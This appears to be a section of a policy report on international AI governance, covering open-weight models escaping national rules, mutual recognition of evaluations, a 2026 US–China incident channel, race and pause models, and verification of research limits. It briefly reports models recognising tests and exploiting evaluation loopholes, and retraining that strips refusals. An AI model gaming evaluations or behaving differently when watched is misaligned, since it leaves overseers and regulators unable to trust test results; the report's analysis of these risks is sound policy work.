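Despite a political turn against regulation, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The three state laws, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the EU's code all include such requirements. Outside scrutiny is also spreading, through the Accord's auditors, Illinois's annual audits and the code's independent evaluators.

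China has begun to address the same subjects, though without binding tests. The 2025 revision of its governance framework gave more attention to catastrophic risks than the first version. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general provision on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Regulatory ideas can spread even where companies don't trade. China's 2021 privacy law borrowed heavily from Europe's, although Beijing was mainly regulating Chinese companies at home.

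Governments also respond to accidents in their own markets. Chinese regulators tightened driver-assistance rules after fatal crashes at home, without a foreign government asking. The Accord also followed domestic incidents, in the United States. If Chinese labs' agents start breaking into outside systems, Beijing will have similar reasons to act. But waiting for each country to have its own accident is dangerous when one country's accident could harm others.

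Similar rules also don't guarantee equal protection. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release. A lab can complete every test the EU or California asks for and still miss a dangerous ability.

### Open weights under other countries' rules

When a lab publishes a model's weights, people can run the model outside the legal system that shaped it. A chatbot on a Chinese website has to pass China's registration process, but the same model running on a server in Texas does not.

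Downloaded models may also be less safe than the developer's online service. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and its online service as much safer, because a separate system there screens requests and answers. Anyone who runs the weights has to rebuild that protection or go without it. CAISI tested downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results describe what an American company would get, not what a user of DeepSeek's app in Beijing would see.

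Users can also remove a model's norms by retraining it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese model avoided. The same kind of retraining can remove refusals to help with weapons. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an American model, Meta's Llama, for military use, although Meta's license forbade it.

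People can still download an open-weight model after a government blocks the service built on it. Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the R1 model from Hugging Face. Laws aimed at developers can also fail to cover the companies that use their models. Airbnb customizes a Qwen model that it did not train, so California's duties for frontier developers would not normally apply to it.

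Open weights also strengthen an argument that a barrier between markets weakens, which is that strict safeguards drive customers to foreign models. An American lab can say that its safeguards achieve little if users who dislike them can switch to a free Chinese model. OpenAI's clause about competitors could cover this case.

European law deals with the problem most directly. It treats publishing a model's weights as putting the model on the EU market, and its exemptions for open models do not apply to those with systemic risk. A company that heavily retrains such a model can become its legal provider. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. Most customization uses far less, so the provider's duties stay with the original developer. The Commission may find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese lab that gives its model away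 and has no office or revenue in Europe.

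## Agreeing on evaluations and standards across separate markets

Governments with different AI rules can still agree on parts of them. Shared vocabulary is the easiest to agree on, and a common limit on development is the hardest. Joint tests and mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them, fall in between. Each harder kind of agreement requires governments to disclose more to one another.

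| Level | What the parties agree | What each has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms and test methods | What counts as a serious incident, for example, and how to measure a dangerous ability | Its definitions and procedures, but nothing about any particular model |
| Joint tests | To test the same models and compare results | Access to models, the skill of its testers and the weaknesses they find |
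| Mutual recognition | To rely on each other's results | How it trains and supervises testers, and their records when an approved model fails |
| Common limits | To cap or pause some development | Where its chips are, what they are running and what its researchers are doing |

Even sharing test methods carries risks. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon are sensitive, and a lab that obtained them could train its model to pass the test.

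### What governments agreed about cars

Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a government authority approves a type of car or part before it goes on sale, and every other member that applies the same regulation must accept that approval. If Germany approves a headlamp, Japan cannot demand another test. The agreement began in Europe, and Japan became the first non-European member in 1998. More than 50 countries now belong, each choosing which regulations to apply.

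The United States stayed out, mainly because it has no approvals to exchange. Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify their own cars, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some of them, tests them and can order a recall. Joining would have meant accepting foreign officials' approvals of cars, under regulations on which European countries held most of the votes.

Washington instead helped negotiate a second agreement, in 1998, and was the first to sign it. Members write global technical regulations by consensus. A country that votes for a regulation must start its own process for adopting it but may still decide not to, and no member has to accept another's tests. China also belongs to this agreement but not to the 1958 one. It worked with the United States, the EU and Japan on a 2018 regulation for electric car safety, so China and the United States have already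 written a common safety method without recognizing each other's results. Adoption can be slow. Members agreed on a regulation to protect pedestrians in 2008, but NHTSA didn't propose an American version until 2024.

It has proved hard to tell whether European and American cars are equally safe. In a 2015 study, researchers at the University of Michigan and several European institutes used data from real crashes to estimate the chance that a crash would kill or seriously injure an occupant, adjusting for the kinds of crashes that happen in each place. American carmakers' trade association paid for the study while the United States and the European Union were negotiating a trade deal.

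| Crashes | American cars | European cars |
|---|---|---|
| Front and side, as they happen in the US | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Front and side, as they happen in Europe | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Rollover, as they happen in the US | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| Rollover, as they happen in Europe | 6.7% | 10.3% |

European cars probably protected people better in front and side crashes, and American cars in rollovers, though the estimates were uncertain. The carmakers had hoped for evidence that European and American standards were equivalent. Full recognition would have admitted cars with weaker rollover protection to the United States, where rollovers cause a large share of deaths. The trade talks failed, but in August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognize each other's car standards. European safety groups objected.

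AI has almost the same problem of mismatched approval systems. Chinese officials test a public chatbot before it can launch, while American developers mostly assess their own models, so the US government has no official certificate to offer China in exchange. The lesson about averages also applies, because a Chinese test that is strict on political content and an American one that is strict on cyberattacks could each pass models that the other would fail.

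Much of the rest does not carry over to AI. A car does not change after it passes a crash test, but users can retrain an open-weight model after it is evaluated, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The Michigan comparison drew on thousands of recorded crashes, and no similar record of AI accidents exists. Publishing an AI test in full can also spoil it, which is not true of a crash test. An unsafe car endangers people where it is sold, whereas a model that escapes control in one country could harm people in others. That gives governments a reason to check foreign models that they would not have for foreign cars.

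### Institutes, standards and the Shanghai organization

National AI safety institutes already run joint tests. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched a network of these institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China was not a founding member.

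In the network's first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1. A second compared the safeguards of two models in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. Small differences in method, such as how many attempts an agent gets, can change a result, so the institutes learned as much about testing as about the models. The models in the first two exercises had open weights, so no lab had to share secrets. In late 2024 the American and British institutes also tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with the companies' consent.

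Open weights let governments test a rival's models without any agreement, as the American center did with DeepSeek's. But governments worry most about unreleased models, which they can't test this way.

China and the United States also sit on the same committee for formal AI standards, run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It held its first full meeting in Beijing in 2018 and has since published common definitions and a standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for how an organization manages AI. Auditors can certify a company against that standard, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a foreign regulator cannot use it to determine whether a particular model will help someone make a pathogen.

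The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai could spread shared terms and train officials in countries that have no institute of their own. It is poorly placed to settle differences between the two leading powers, because the United States is not a member. A government could belong to both the Shanghai organization and the network, and might be able to carry methods between them.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

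On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the discussion as part of wider consultations on trade.

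After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue." Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

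Bessent raised expectations in a November 10 speech by saying that the United States and China would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) discusses the speech and adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week after the speech, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

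Trump and Xi agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an aggregator's summary. The one concrete commitment was to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said the leaders had agreed to (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). On the same day, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

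None of these accounts mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of test methods or a definition of an incident. The leaders' conversation may have taken the session's place, or officials may have met without announcing it. The military pledge extends one that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge is easy to sign because it requires neither side to disclose anything, but for the same reason neither can check that the other is complying. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

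The incident channel could be useful even if the dialogue stalls. If an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the two sides would have to agree on what to report, and each warning would reveal something about what the sender's models can do.

### Whether seeing a rival's progress slows a race

Joint tests and inspections show rivals how capable each other's models are. Economists and political scientists disagree about whether that makes a race safer.

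Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that it can make matters worse in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, which ends in disaster with probability 1 − *s*. For two teams that consider losing as bad as a disaster, the model gives these chances of disaster:

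| Maximum capability | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, the follower cuts safety as far as it can, and the leader keeps only as much safety as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Real labs already know their own capability, so the comparison that matters for an inspection agreement is between the last two columns, where openness raises the chance of disaster by 0 to 9 percentage points.

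In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also compare races under different information conditions, and Gan describes their central question as how uncertainty and the decisiveness of the race affect risk. A change to Armstrong's model shows why decisiveness matters. Suppose each 0.1 of extra score adds only 6.25 percentage points to a team's chance of winning. If neither team knows who is ahead, both choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If both know that one leads by 0.6, the leader raises its safety level to 1 and the follower drops to 0.6. Openness lowers the chance of disaster to 15 percent here because the leader, which wins 62.5 percent of the time, becomes more careful.

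Teams in these examples choose once and cannot respond to what they later see. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances more slowly than a firm can race, and danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. A firm that is pacing stays level with safety knowledge. Each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

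Each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, when the other releases an internal model to the public. If one secretly speeds up, the other finds out too late to erase the lead. When the danger is low, the firms race even if the delay is short. When the danger is high enough, they can keep pacing however long the delay is. At levels of danger in between, pacing works only if the delay is short enough.

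Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the yearly hazard is constant, pacing fails whatever the delay when the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and holds whatever the delay when it is at least (1 − *g*)α. One example in Fudenberg and Koh uses *g* = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a discount rate of 3. If these are read as yearly rates, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.6, or roughly a 45 percent chance of disaster in a year spent ahead of safety, pacing holds for delays of up to about one month. The limit rises to three months at a hazard of 0.75 and seven months at 0.9.

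Racing together remains an equilibrium however long or short the delay is, so openness makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators embedded in a lab could shorten the delay. They model firms but think their results may also apply to the United States and China.

The models differ mainly in what a rival can do with the information. In Armstrong's model, a team that learns the race is close can only cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can also threaten to speed up if the other does, which deters cheating. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits governments better, since they can respond for years, but Armstrong's fits when each side thinks the next training run will decide everything.

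Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable can also help. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a moderate amount of it widens the range of conditions in which two countries prefer to pause. An inspection that revealed how close a rival was to superintelligence could remove that uncertainty. A government that wants the benefits of openness while preserving the uncertainty would seek proof that its rival is keeping to a limit, without asking how good the rival's best model is.

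### How long a pause could hold

A pause agreement can weaken even if both countries obey it, because their computing power keeps growing. Gan models two governments that both stop capability research and continue safety research. If the follower starts cheating in the second year, it has more computing power than it had in the first, so it reaches the leader's frozen capability sooner. The leader has only that catch-up time, 12 months at the start of the pause, to notice and respond.

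Each country values mutual restraint at 2.5 and an open race at 1. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2. The governments pay for monitoring that produces an average of *m* findings a month when someone is cheating, at a cost to each of 27*m*. If the leader has *w* months to respond, it catches a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*), and the cheat then gets only the value of an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once

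*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)] / *w* = 0.383/*w*

Neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring cost needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 |
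| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, and from then on at least one country would rather race. This date assumes a planned 36-month pause, a leader that can restart immediately, and a follower that takes a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The cost passes 1.5 earlier, at month 10.9, if either restarting takes two months or computing power doubles every three months instead of six.

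In Gan's simulation, the agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors verify it. This cuts the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third, which makes cooperation more valuable. Halving the cost of monitoring, without any promise about safety research, extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then only 4.2 months of the pause remain, less than the follower needs to catch up, so cheating could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart and the model no longer applies. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start.

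At the start, monitoring would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a secret program in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, and many governments would refuse to accept that risk from a rival.

The exact dates deserve little confidence, because Gan chose the values of cooperation and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The dates also assume milder dangers than the rest of the model. With the model's own 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, racing looks worse than falling behind, so the threat to restart is not believable at first. The agreement then works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a 25 percent chance, the agreement is less valuable and lasts only a few days. The model also treats a temporary lead as decisive, although in the main scenario a frozen leader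 overtaken by a cheating follower would still finish first after restarting.

The result that matters most for policy is that an agreement lasts longer when the two sides have less similar computing power. It lasts 2.5 months if the follower has a little over a sixth of the leader's computing power, and 8 months if it has a fourteenth. Current estimates of the American lead fall between those cases, so export controls that widen the gap would give an agreement more time. But they would also make China expect less from an open race. If the leader would win 55 percent of the strategic control at stake instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and in Gan's main case the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9.

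### Checking compliance with a limit

Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but leaves out what inspectors might learn. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, from interviews and whistleblowers to full-time auditors inside labs. Reviewing training code would reveal a lab's methods, checking declared chips would reveal what it is building, and monitoring employees' devices would reveal nearly everything.

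Large training runs are the easiest activity to find, and small experiments are much harder. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the methods behind two leading open models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work on eight chips often fail at scale, so a secret program would eventually need larger experiments. It would also need people able to advance the frontier, and their number is limited, plausibly to tens of thousands. But AI systems could soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

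Other industries offer precedents for inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, but no country has ever used that right. Scher suggests that, to protect trade secrets, an AI system could read a lab's code and tell inspectors only whether the code breaks the agreement. Both sides would have to trust that this system was hard to fool and ran whenever it should.

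Restraint also depends on promises about what the leader will do with its lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that this would be very difficult if everyone were certain that the United States would gain an overwhelming advantage, since a government with hostile plans could pretend to be restrained until it had one. It would be easier if rivals doubted that such an advantage was possible or would last.

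### Whether separate markets help or hinder agreement

Lower commercial stakes could make agreement easier. A lab that sells nothing in China has no customers there to lose if a common limit delays its next model, so it has less reason to lobby against the limit. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a smaller advantage for the winner also makes a mutual pause easier to sustain.

But that advantage is mainly strategic, and a market barrier does not divide the strategic gain. The agreement in Gan's main example lasts 18.9 months. By Gan's formulas, it would last about 30 months if each country valued strategic control a quarter less, and about 14 if each valued it a quarter more. Barriers that make each government more suspicious of the other could easily raise the value they place on strategic control, and that would outweigh any help the agreement gets from smaller sales.

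Rivals can agree to limit dangerous technology without trading much, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Their nuclear arms treaties included inspections and promises not to interfere with each other's satellites. They had separate economies and few common customers, but each could destroy the other. An AI agreement could rest on the same kind of shared danger if both governments believed the danger was real.

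Mutual recognition of evaluations depends on trade. Carmakers wanted it because they were paying to test the same car twice. OpenAI does not sell in China, so a Chinese certificate would save it nothing, and no American customer is asking for one. Separate markets also leave few auditing firms with clients in both countries, and such firms would be well placed to compare the two evaluation systems from the inside. Telecoms companies kept a single mobile standard under similar political pressure, partly because they earned royalties and sold equipment in each other's markets.

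Separate supply chains make common limits harder to check. When Chinese labs train on Nvidia chips, American officials can estimate their computing power from sales and rental records. They know much less about Huawei's output, and export controls push Chinese labs toward Huawei's chips. Scher points out that only a few companies, including SMIC, make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could still count new chips at the factory. That would require Beijing to open SMIC to foreigners, which it has little reason to do while Washington is trying to cut SMIC off from foreign tools.

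Third countries could encourage labs in both markets to adopt common evaluations. If India, Brazil and the EU asked every lab for the same test report before buying its models, OpenAI and Alibaba would both have a commercial reason to produce comparable results. Singapore, which belongs to the network of institutes and hosts many Chinese AI firms, could run some of the tests. This scheme would not require the US and China to trust each other first, but it would cover only models that labs want to sell, leaving out the internal models that matter most for a race.
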